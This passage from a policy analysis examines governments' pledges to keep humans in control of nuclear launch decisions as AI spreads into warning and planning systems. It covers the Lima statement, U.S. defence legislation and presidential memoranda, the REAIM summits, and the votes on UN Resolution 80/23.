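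The second interpretation is dangerous for the pledge because the same argument would help to justify programmed retaliation. The two cases can be separated by what the leader knows. A president who launches a missile knows that a war has begun and where the missile will go, while a leader who programs a response years ahead knows neither when nor why it will fire. By that test, a drone that only chooses its route to a fixed target is still carrying out a human decision, but one that waits near an enemy coast for days and selects a target or decides whether to detonate is not. The Lima statement rules out such a drone if "use" means the explosion, but perhaps not if it means the launch. China's white paper may be clearer on this case because it applies to weapons systems as well as decisions, provided that Beijing counts the drone as a "relevant" system.

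None of the six texts addresses a non-nuclear, AI-directed attack on an opponent's nuclear command system. The attacker has not decided to use nuclear weapons, so its pledge does not apply. The victim could keep every promise about human control and still respond with nuclear weapons. In the 2022 posture review, the Pentagon kept open a role for nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear "attacks that have strategic effect". A victim whose sensors have failed might also mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. SIPRI (2025) says more generally that military AI outside the nuclear forces can change the conditions in which leaders make nuclear decisions.

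In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, argues that autonomous weapons could strike sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He cites an Indian attack during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. That conflict stayed conventional, so it shows that such attacks happen but not that they lead to nuclear use. The American plan to connect nuclear and conventional command networks would add to the risk, because an enemy who aimed at one might damage the other. The closest thing to a relevant promise is the call for prudence in military AI that accompanied the Lima statement, but that call forbids nothing specific.

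### Does a person's presence amount to control?

Critics often say that the pledges rule out only what nobody planned to do. Perry World House observes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon by itself, a scenario governments have found "relatively easy to disavow". It sees the danger in how armed forces build AI into their training, doctrine and routines. Sullivan's remark in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI supports this criticism.

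Meanwhile, AI is spreading in the work that comes before a decision. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of a speech, Kimball quotes two commanders of American nuclear forces. The first said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage", and his successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they made it possible to analyse vast streams of data. Neither remark shows that AI is judging missile warnings, since Strategic Command has many other tasks. But "informing" refers to this kind of analysis, and the Lima statement does not clearly cover it.

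Four days before the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) also argued that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI dealt adequately with decision-support software or autonomous weapons, both of which create new routes to nuclear escalation. The agreement Biden and Xi then announced left both subjects out, apart from the line on prudence.

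A deeper criticism is that a person who depends on information made by a machine may not be in control even when making the final choice. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) makes a version of this argument about warfare in general. It says that human judgment matters most, morally and practically, at the steps of the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it) where data is combined and analyzed. If machines take over that judgment, it argues, a person who remains at those steps is "ineffectual in almost any sense and for almost any purpose". This claim is about people involved in the analysis. A president, unlike an analyst, can still refuse to launch, no matter what the screen shows. But he chooses between options that rest on the analysis, and if nobody has judged the analysis, his refusal would have to come from instinct or a general rule.

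Automation bias makes the problem worse. People tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgment, especially under stress. Kimball adds that AI systems often appear confident when they are wrong, and that a menu of responses written by an algorithm may "neglect creative, human-centered solutions". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a more gradual change, in which AI takes over sensing, targeting and parts of judgment without replacing human decisions outright, and people reorganise their work around it.

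The pledges promise that a person will be involved, but not how often that person will catch a mistake. Suppose warning software produces false alarms that would lead to a launch if everyone believed them. If the people who see these alarms reject nine out of ten, a mistaken launch is one-tenth as likely as it would be without them. If they reject none, their presence makes no difference, even though the state has kept a human in the loop every time.

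A person's ability to judge an AI system's warning depends largely on having evidence from another source. In the American system, infrared satellites give the first alert, and ground radars confirm or refute it minutes later. An officer who sees both sets of data can compare them. If an AI system combines them into a single score, the officer can only believe the score or doubt it, and if he doubted it without a reason, he would reject true warnings as often as false ones.

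In the best-known case of a human catching a mistake, a satellite warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Petrov discounted the alert and did not report it to his superiors because he knew the system was new and untested. The center argues that with a modern AI system he might have faced dozens of high-confidence alerts at once and had to acknowledge each one. This is speculation, and a better system might not have raised the alarm at all. But the case shows why the stage at which a person works matters. Petrov was informing a decision and had no authority to launch anything, so a state could replace him with software without breaking the Lima promise, though doing so would break the commitment in the joint paper.

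Defenders of the pledges can therefore reply that the criticism is mostly about Lima. The 2022 wording covers "informing", and it includes control as well as involvement. If Britain, France and the United States apply it seriously, somebody must be able to question the classification of a launch before the president hears about it. The text supports this reply, but each government decides which actions are critical and how much a person must do, and none of the three has said publicly what it has decided.

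Dependence on machines is also older than AI. Leaders have relied on radars and computers to detect approaching missiles since the Cold War. More machine-made information could even increase control if it is better information, as the British ministry hoped in its 2022 strategy. Perry World House's essay acknowledges that, "in a perfect world", people who hand technical detail to AI would have more time for strategic choices. These benefits depend on how armed forces use the time saved. A president has more control if given that time to decide, but less if planners use it to speed up the response.

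A pledge can be useful even if it rules out something that nobody plans to do. Governments can agree most easily before anyone has built the system or come to depend on it. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so agreements made now can govern capabilities that will still be taking shape for years. Plans can also change under pressure. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a state may automate more of its nuclear forces because it fears being left behind, particularly if it doubts its weapons would survive a first strike. A leader who had publicly promised human control would at least have to explain the change.

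Sullivan presented the Lima statement as only a starting point, and agreement may have required vague wording. A longer text would have forced the two governments to discuss procedures that both keep secret. States' positions on other texts are also consistent with this explanation. Three allies agreed on the broad wording of 2022, two rivals agreed only on the narrow wording of Lima, and all five recognised nuclear powers opposed Resolution 80/23, which covers whole systems. Politics also explains much of this pattern, above all Russia's absence from the joint paper.

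SIPRI finds that states generally accept human control over nuclear decisions but do not agree on how to define it or put it into practice. Agreements that leave the term undefined postpone this dispute, and SIPRI warns that the lack of clarity could slow the development of norms and standards.

The need for agreement also cannot explain vagueness in a promise that a government wrote alone, as Britain did in its strategy. When a member of Parliament asked in 2026 what safeguards applied to AI in the systems of Britain's nuclear submarines, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that research on the risks was under way and repeated the promise of "human political control", according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Secrecy is a better explanation for Britain's vagueness, and it justifies withholding the details of the warning system. But a government could say whether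 an officer must check a machine's warning before the prime minister sees it, and this would tell an enemy little of use.

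## Have the pledges become law or orders at home?

Officers in warning centres and the engineers who design the software there work under laws, orders and written procedures, so a pledge to other governments binds them only once their own government has put it into one of these. The United States has done the most in public. Congress has declared a policy on AI and nuclear weapons but has not banned anything, and Biden issued a ban that Trump withdrew in June 2026.

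| American measure | Effect on nuclear use | Enforcement and waivers | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck, 2023 | Would have barred federal money for launches decided by AI | Control of spending | Not enacted |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Banned the use of AI to get around launch procedures | Orders within the government; the president could cancel it | Withdrawn |
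| Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Declares a policy, bans nothing | No penalty, and so nothing to waive | In force |
| Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 | No nuclear ban; Congress must hear of waivers of the rules on autonomous weapons | A duty to report | In force |
| Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 | Would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate | No exceptions reported | Not enacted |
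| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Would ban AI from nuclear targeting | Depends on the final text | Not enacted |

### Section 1638

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few "must-pass" bills, which makes it a convenient place for rules on military AI. The act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, contains the only statement on AI and nuclear use that Congress is known to have enacted.

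Section 1638 has two parts, according to the text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws. The first is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and help scientists model how weapons work, as long as particular care is taken over security. In the second, Congress declares it "the policy of the United States" that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards listed are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear employment.

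Congress did not define "positive human actions". The phrase most naturally means that someone must act, such as by turning a key, before a weapon fires. That would require a human "in the loop", rather than one "on the loop" who merely has the chance to object. But the phrase applies only to carrying out the president's decision. Congress assumed that the president makes the decision, and it did not require human action in the warning and analysis beforehand. In the Lima statement, by contrast, Biden and Xi addressed the decision but not its execution.

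The campaign group Encode says it helped develop the section with congressional staff. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* claims that the measure keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". That overstates what Congress passed. The operative words are "should not", and the section sets no penalty, withholds no money and makes no official responsible for compliance. It also has no waiver clause, though a non-binding provision hardly needs one.

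### The difference between a policy and a ban

If an Air Force office wanted to buy software that would receive a launch order and fire the missiles without a crew, section 1638 would require its lawyers to consider whether the software compromises the principle of positive human action, which it plainly does. But if the defence secretary approved the purchase anyway, the section would give a court very little to enforce. Members of Congress could object, hold hearings and cut the programme's budget the following year, but they could do all of that without section 1638.

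A prohibition would make the purchase or use unlawful, so a contracting officer would have legal grounds to refuse, as would a commander ordered to switch the system on. A funding ban takes effect earlier because it bars officials from spending public money on the activity, and auditors can look for that spending in peacetime. A ban could still fail, because nuclear programmes are secret, courts are reluctant to rule on military operations, and a president might argue that Congress cannot restrict the commander in chief in this way.

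In 2023, three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck, proposed a bill to bar funding for launches decided by AI. Congress did not pass it, and the following year adopted the policy statement instead of a prohibition.

### Later defence acts

The act for fiscal year 2026 has nearly two dozen provisions on AI. None of the major ones that Basumallik and colleagues discuss bans AI from nuclear launch decisions. The closest is section 1061, which concerns Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons in general.

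Under that directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need". Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days after any waiver, in an unclassified notice that identifies the weapon and gives the reason and expected duration. The section does not give Congress the power to block a waiver.

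The directive's standard is also looser than the nuclear pledge. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and then deploying a weapon that acts by itself. If applied to nuclear weapons, this standard could permit the programmed retaliation that the 2022 joint paper seems to exclude.

Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, whose tasks include designing guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making". Its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June 2026 they had found no public sign that it existed.

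The strongest proposal so far is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The proposal would "categorically prohibit" using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of its text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

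The word "detonation" would close a gap in the Lima statement, because it also covers a drone that a human launches but whose software determines whether it explodes. Otherwise the draft is as narrow as the Lima sentence. The ban covers the decision to start a launch, but not the software that classifies a warning, ranks the president's options or transmits the order. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. Even if the draft became law, section 1638 would still be the only enacted text on how people carry out a launch order, and it would still be only a policy.

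The draft's general rules on autonomous weapons could also affect nuclear forces if the Pentagon applied them there. Operators would need a way to supervise and stop a system, the armed forces would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and a central register would list failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work against a capable enemy. The Arms Control Association reports that the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might have too few people to do the work.

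The House of Representatives' version, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. They do not mention a nuclear ban in the House text. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers have to agree on one text, and negotiators could drop the ban or soften it into another statement of policy. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put guardrails on military AI into the act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

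### Biden's order of October 2024

A president can bind the armed forces and intelligence agencies by order faster than Congress can by law. Biden issued such an order, the national security memorandum NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, about three weeks before the Lima meeting. Senior National Security Council officials issued an accompanying framework that sorted uses of AI into prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses and uses that affect federal employees, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

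Agencies could adopt a high-impact use of AI if they followed a detailed set of precautions, as Breaking Defense (2024) reported, but they could not adopt a prohibited use. The administration put nuclear launch in the prohibited category. Nover writes that it "explicitly prohibited" using AI to get around existing launch protocols.

This ban was binding on the people who build and run American systems. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) ordered that military uses of AI "shall adhere to" the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary principles that the United States had announced a year earlier. The declaration remained voluntary for other countries, but American agencies now had to follow its principles.

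Only the executive branch could enforce the framework, though. A superior could discipline an official who ignored it, but the president could cancel it without asking Congress.

### What survived the change of president

On 23 January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump told senior officials to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). If the promise of human control had depended on Biden's approach to AI, it should have disappeared then.

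The Trump administration was dismantling much of Biden's AI policy, but it renewed the promise of a human "in the loop". According to the Arms Control Association, its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference repeated the sentence from Biden's 2022 posture review in slightly shortened form. The US delegation also drew attention to the report at the conference and held a side event to discuss it.

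Trump rescinded the order behind the promise, NSM-25, weeks after the report. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance that NSM-25 had called for, so its list of prohibited uses was rescinded too. The published part of the new memorandum contains no rule on nuclear weapons.

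Trump probably did not withdraw NSM-25 to automate nuclear launch. He complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and he replaced the whole memorandum, not just the nuclear item. The procedures under which only the president can order nuclear use also predate NSM-25 and do not depend on it. But officials can no longer check a published list of banned uses to see whether an AI tool is allowed in nuclear command and control.

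Some of the new memorandum's general language could partly serve the same purpose. Trump promised to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command", which he defined as a succession of "individuals", and software that issued its own launch order would break that chain. He also required AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". This domestic standard describes a human on the loop, which is weaker than the human in the loop that the national report promised foreign governments.

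Classified documents may narrow the gap between the pledges and domestic rules. Trump ordered a classified annex and an updated Directive 3000.09, both due by early September, and either could contain a nuclear rule. A secret rule can bind American officers, but it would not reassure anyone abroad.

Observers disagree about the direction of the new policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare thinks the administration has become more cautious than it was in 2025, because the memorandum requires rigorous testing and security. Both can be right, because the first compares the policy with Biden's order and the second compares it with the administration's own position in 2025. The comparison with Biden's order matters more for nuclear weapons, where general requirements have replaced a specific ban.

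Trump also required agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. A supplier that disliked how the Pentagon used its software in nuclear command and control would therefore have little power to stop it. The requirement followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons.

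Section 1638, by contrast, is still in force, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. The change of government removed the American text with the strongest wording and left the weaker one in place. This is a good argument for the Senate committee's draft, which would put a ban in a statute, so that a president could not revoke it the same way.

Newer nuclear guidance has not publicly closed this gap. In August 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons after a Nuclear Strategy Review led by Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command. The changes would give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Colby said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options".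 The officials' remarks, as reported there, do not mention AI or human control.

The revision could still affect how much the pledge has to cover. A longer list of limited strikes means more planning and comparison of options, which AI could speed up. The planners may also put less emphasis on destroying enemy weapons before they can be used, which might ease the pressure to decide quickly.

### Britain, France and China

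British and French rules reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the prime minister and the president, which excludes a launch ordered by a machine alone. Neither country is known to have a law or published order on AI in nuclear command and control. The rules don't cover how far software may shape what the leader sees before deciding, although both governments promised human control over "informing" the decision in the 2022 joint paper.

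The British promise still rests on the 2022 defence AI strategy. The Arms Control Association lists nothing from Britain after the 2024 Blueprint for Action, including any national report from 2026. The list may be incomplete, and Pollard did repeat the promise of "human political control" to Parliament in 2026. But a minister's answer to a question is a political commitment by the government, not an order to the navy, which operates Britain's nuclear submarines.

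France, whose only pledge in 2022 was the joint paper, has since gone slightly further. According to the Arms Control Association, its 2026 national report recalled that commitment in a section on "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". French officials thus presented human control as part of the doctrine that reserves the decision for the president. But the report only describes French policy to other governments, and any orders that carry it out are secret.

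China has no publicly known equivalent of section 1638 or Biden's framework. The November 2025 white paper is the closest thing to a domestic text, but its sentence on human control begins "it is essential to ensure", which reads at least as much like advice to all governments as an instruction to Chinese forces. The white paper does not seem to have reassured the Trump administration. In the June memorandum, the White House accused unnamed "competitors" of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it gave no evidence and did not mention nuclear weapons.

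## Why has the pledge not become a rule for all states?

The United States tried to extend the 2022 promise to other countries within seven months of making it. In February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, Bonnie Jenkins presented a Political Declaration on the military use of AI. The declaration listed things that states "should" do. One item repeated the joint paper's sentence on human control and involvement in nuclear decisions almost word for word.

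The final version of the declaration, which the State Department published in November 2023, no longer included the sentence on nuclear weapons. The more than fifty states that have endorsed that version therefore promised nothing about nuclear weapons by doing so. Biden's framework of October 2024 ordered American agencies to follow the declaration, but the declaration no longer covered nuclear use, so only the framework's separate ban did.

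American officials do not seem to have explained in public why they cut the sentence. Most of the governments they hoped to recruit own no nuclear weapons and had nothing to promise. Those that campaign for disarmament may also have disliked endorsing a rule about how to use the weapons properly. Egypt and others had made the same complaint about risk reduction in 2022. Cutting the sentence would have avoided that argument and left the rest of the declaration intact. This explanation is a guess, and what happened in Seoul a year later counts against it.

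### The Seoul Blueprint

The sentence returned in September 2024, at the second REAIM summit. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint for Action, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024), and so endorsed "human control and involvement" in the actions critical to nuclear employment. About as many states have endorsed the Political Declaration, which lacks the sentence, so the sentence can't have been much of an obstacle. The drafters in Seoul may have helped by adding a reassurance that the sentence did not prejudice the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

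Four nuclear-armed states endorsed the Blueprint, but three had already made the promise in 2022, so Pakistan was the only addition. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima. Russia rejects the summits altogether.

The Blueprint brought in dozens of governments without nuclear weapons and one with them. Those dozens of endorsements had some value because they showed that the Western wording was acceptable well beyond the three allies who wrote it. But the summits could not produce a common rule for nuclear-armed states while China, Russia and India stayed out.

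The summits then lost momentum. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the third was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. Only about a third of the countries at that summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed the closing declaration. China again did not endorse, and this time neither did the United States.

### How Mexico's resolution came about

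The UN General Assembly has an advantage over the summits because all nine nuclear-armed states are members. In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged all nine in a report on military AI to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons. The next month Mexico began consultations on a resolution about AI in nuclear command and control.

Mexico submitted the draft resolution in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the document. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and which every nuclear-armed state has refused to join. The sponsors did not mention that treaty in the draft and kept their requests modest. Mexico's delegate told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the resolution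 would cost nothing and create no new body or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

In the preamble, the sponsors quoted the existing promises with approval. They took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". They also quoted the 2022 sentence but attributed it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had signed the same paper. They may have thought that naming the United States once, alongside China, was enough.

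In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, but the resolution is not legally binding. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, and to tell other governments about them voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and the fourth puts the subject on the following year's agenda.

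Some supporters thought the sponsors had given away too much. Egypt's delegate said that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations, and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back" on Mexico's attempts to find common ground (the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). Switzerland credited the revisions with broadening support, but still found the text too vague about what human control means for nuclear weapons and about how states should follow up.

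### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan, the remaining nuclear-armed states, abstained, so no state with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

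| State | Vote | Official reason | Earlier promise of human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | Yes, since 2022 |
| Russia | Against | Premature; nuclear-armed states should discuss it first; no agreed definitions | No, first made in 2026 |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons, according to RSIS | Yes, in Lima |
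| India | Abstained | Complex subject, no shared concepts, technology should not be stigmatised | None listed before the vote |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Text too narrow; overlooks differences between nuclear-armed states | Yes, since 2024 |
| Israel | Against | None given in committee | No |
| North Korea | Against | None given in committee | No |

The Assembly voted the same day on a broader resolution about military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. It received 49 more votes in favour than Resolution 80/23, which suggests that many governments were willing to discuss military AI at the United Nations but wary of a text about nuclear command. Allies that depend on American nuclear protection were divided on Resolution 80/23. Japan abstained, while Australia voted for it.

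### The Western explanation

After the committee vote, France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. Its *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) said the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their 2022 promise of human control and involvement. The Trump administration had therefore renewed that promise six months before it did so in its own report to the NPT conference.

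The complaint about benefits is partly accurate. One paragraph of the preamble discusses AI's possible benefits, but only for disarmament, such as checking that states have kept their agreements and making reductions hard to reverse. The sponsors did not mention that AI might spot a false alarm or give a leader more time. They also wanted any AI connected with nuclear weapons to help reduce risks "in support of nuclear disarmament", which a government that wanted AI for better targeting could not honestly accept.

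Saying too little about the benefits of AI is hardly a sufficient reason to oppose the resolution, since other governments made the same complaint and did not vote no. Australia wanted more on the opportunities of AI but voted in favour because it thought the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Switzerland also voted in favour, although it thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities and abstained.

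The three governments probably had different reasons for voting together. The United States also opposed the broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote after the vote* on the broader resolution, it rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called such efforts a violation of national sovereignty. With that policy, Washington would have had trouble supporting any UN resolution on the subject, even one that emphasized benefits.

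France and Britain did not share this objection. They were among the sponsors of the broader resolution, as Bruun and colleagues note, so they accepted a UN discussion of AI in war but not of its role in nuclear command. RSIS suggests that all the nuclear powers that voted no wanted to avoid creating expectations about how they should behave, which even a non-binding resolution can do.

The votes on individual paragraphs support this reading a little. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States as the states that asked for votes on the draft. Delegates voted separately on only two paragraphs, one in the preamble about the technical flaws of AI and one that put the subject on the next year's agenda. Seven states in committee and eight in the full Assembly opposed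 the agenda paragraph, which had nothing to do with the benefits of AI. No state forced a separate vote on the demand for human control.

### Can a state make the promise and reject the demand?

A government can promise something and then vote against a demand for it without contradicting itself. The resolution also went further than the three governments' 2022 promise. They promised human control over "critical" actions, while the resolution applies to whole systems. It also calls on governments to publish how they will put human control into practice, which the three had never offered to do.

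States also have a legal reason for caution. They can become bound by a rule of customary international law without signing anything, if enough states follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. Lawyers sometimes cite General Assembly resolutions as evidence of that belief. A state that objects openly and consistently while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. In the same speech of 31 October, France, Britain and the United States denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary law, so their lawyers were aware of this risk. They declared that they keep humans in control, but by voting no they avoided any suggestion that the law requires them to.

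But the vote makes the promise look weaker. The three governments could have shown that they accepted the principle by asking for a separate vote on the first paragraph, supporting it, and then opposing the resolution as a whole. They could also have abstained, as China did. By voting no, they treated human control as their own policy, which they may reword or withdraw without anyone else's agreement. The United States reworded it the following spring, leaving out "all actions critical to". Governments without nuclear weapons have good reason to want a firmer commitment.

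### Russia and China

Russia gave the fullest explanation of any opponent and urged other states to vote no. Its delegate said that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. He called the initiative "clearly premature" because governments have no shared understanding of AI or of human control. He argued that without agreed terms, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

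Russia's point about definitions is fair, and Switzerland made a milder version of it. But in the third paragraph the sponsors called for the common understandings that Russia said were missing. If governments need agreed terms first, that is a reason to start the work. Russia also failed to meet its own standard a few months later, when it told the NPT conference that human involvement was "decisive" in its nuclear forces without defining what that meant.

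China's reasons are harder to establish. RSIS reports only that they resembled those of the other nuclear powers. The resolution quoted Xi's promise and encouraged other states to copy it, so China could hardly vote against it, although the United States did. The request to publish national policies was probably the main difficulty. In the same committee debate, China's delegate objected to another resolution's language on nuclear transparency. He argued that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose, according to its own conditions, and that uniform standards were unrealistic. Mexico had also made disclosure voluntary in its resolution, but the second paragraph still specified what a good policy would contain.

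### India and Pakistan

India used its explanation to make its own promise. Its delegate said on 3 November 2025 that "India's position is that decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". In February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, India went further and adopted the usual phrase, stating that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Like the Lima statement, both statements cover the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning and planning that come before it.

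India's delegate said the country abstained because the subject was complex and needed more discussion, AI might improve nuclear command and control, and "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". The last objection is overstated. The sponsors demanded human control over command systems "including those that integrate" AI, so they assumed that states would use the technology and did not ask them to stop.

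The promise constrains India little at present. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian research institute, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short or medium term, partly because its politicians guard their control of the weapons and its defence AI industry is young. Like China, India plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, so speed matters less to it. But the analysts warn against "doctrinal rigidity". They want India to respond to its rivals' use of AI with more agility and to upgrade its command system so that it could still retaliate after an attack. India's promise would allow such an upgrade as long as people made the final decision.

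Pakistan, unusually, wanted the resolution to cover more. It argued that AI creates nuclear dangers outside command and control and that the text ignored them, RSIS reports. It also complained that the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run their command and control systems and what they disclose about them.

Pakistan's conflict with India in May 2025 helps explain the first complaint. Four months after the fighting, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast "dual-capable" cruise missiles against another, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the side under attack may not know which one is coming. Asif wanted a ban on military AI that operates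 without meaningful human control. A rule confined to nuclear command systems would not cover the weapons he described.

Pakistan has an obvious interest in this argument, since limits on autonomous conventional weapons would restrain a richer neighbour, though that doesn't make the danger less real. Because of this interest, India and Pakistan would want a common rule to cover different things. India objects to singling out a technology, while Pakistan wants the rule to extend to battlefield weapons. Each has made a promise to the world, but they have no known joint statement like the one made in Lima.

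The two promises, as worded, also differ in scope. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul Blueprint and so accepted human control over the actions that inform and execute a nuclear decision, while India has accepted it only for the decision itself. Taken literally, these commitments would require Pakistan to keep people involved in judging whether an Indian missile was incoming, but would let India leave the same judgment about a Pakistani missile to software.

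### After the vote

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. This guarantees an opportunity for debate but not a new resolution, which a government would have to write and sponsor. It is not clear whether any government did so that autumn. Australia had encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear powers, whose votes would matter more than a larger majority.

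Countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons have continued to call for human control at their own meetings. The 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons did so on 4 December 2026, at the end of a conference in New York, citing the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). None of the nuclear powers attended. Like the Blueprint, the call came mainly from governments without nuclear weapons.

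### The 2026 review conference

The NPT review conference of 27 April to 22 May 2026 looked like a better opportunity. By its end, all five recognised nuclear powers had made some public statement about human control, up from three in 2022, and many states without nuclear weapons were asking for it.

Even so, the members would have had to choose a wording. The five powers agreed most closely on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never accepted the 2022 wording about actions that inform and execute a decision, and Russia preferred to describe its practice in its own terms. Wording narrow enough for all five to accept might have disappointed the states that had just voted for human control over whole command systems. Many of those states also insist that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament, and Mexico had written "pending the total elimination of nuclear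 weapons" into three of the four operative paragraphs of its resolution. The Western powers had doubts about texts that called for faster disarmament than they were pursuing.

The members never agreed on a final document, even after the chair cut the draft back to basic principles. A new commitment on AI would probably have been cut. In any case, the document as a whole required consensus, so even a sentence about human control that everyone liked would have been lost with the rest. Only the statements that France, Russia and the United States had made in their own national reports were unaffected.

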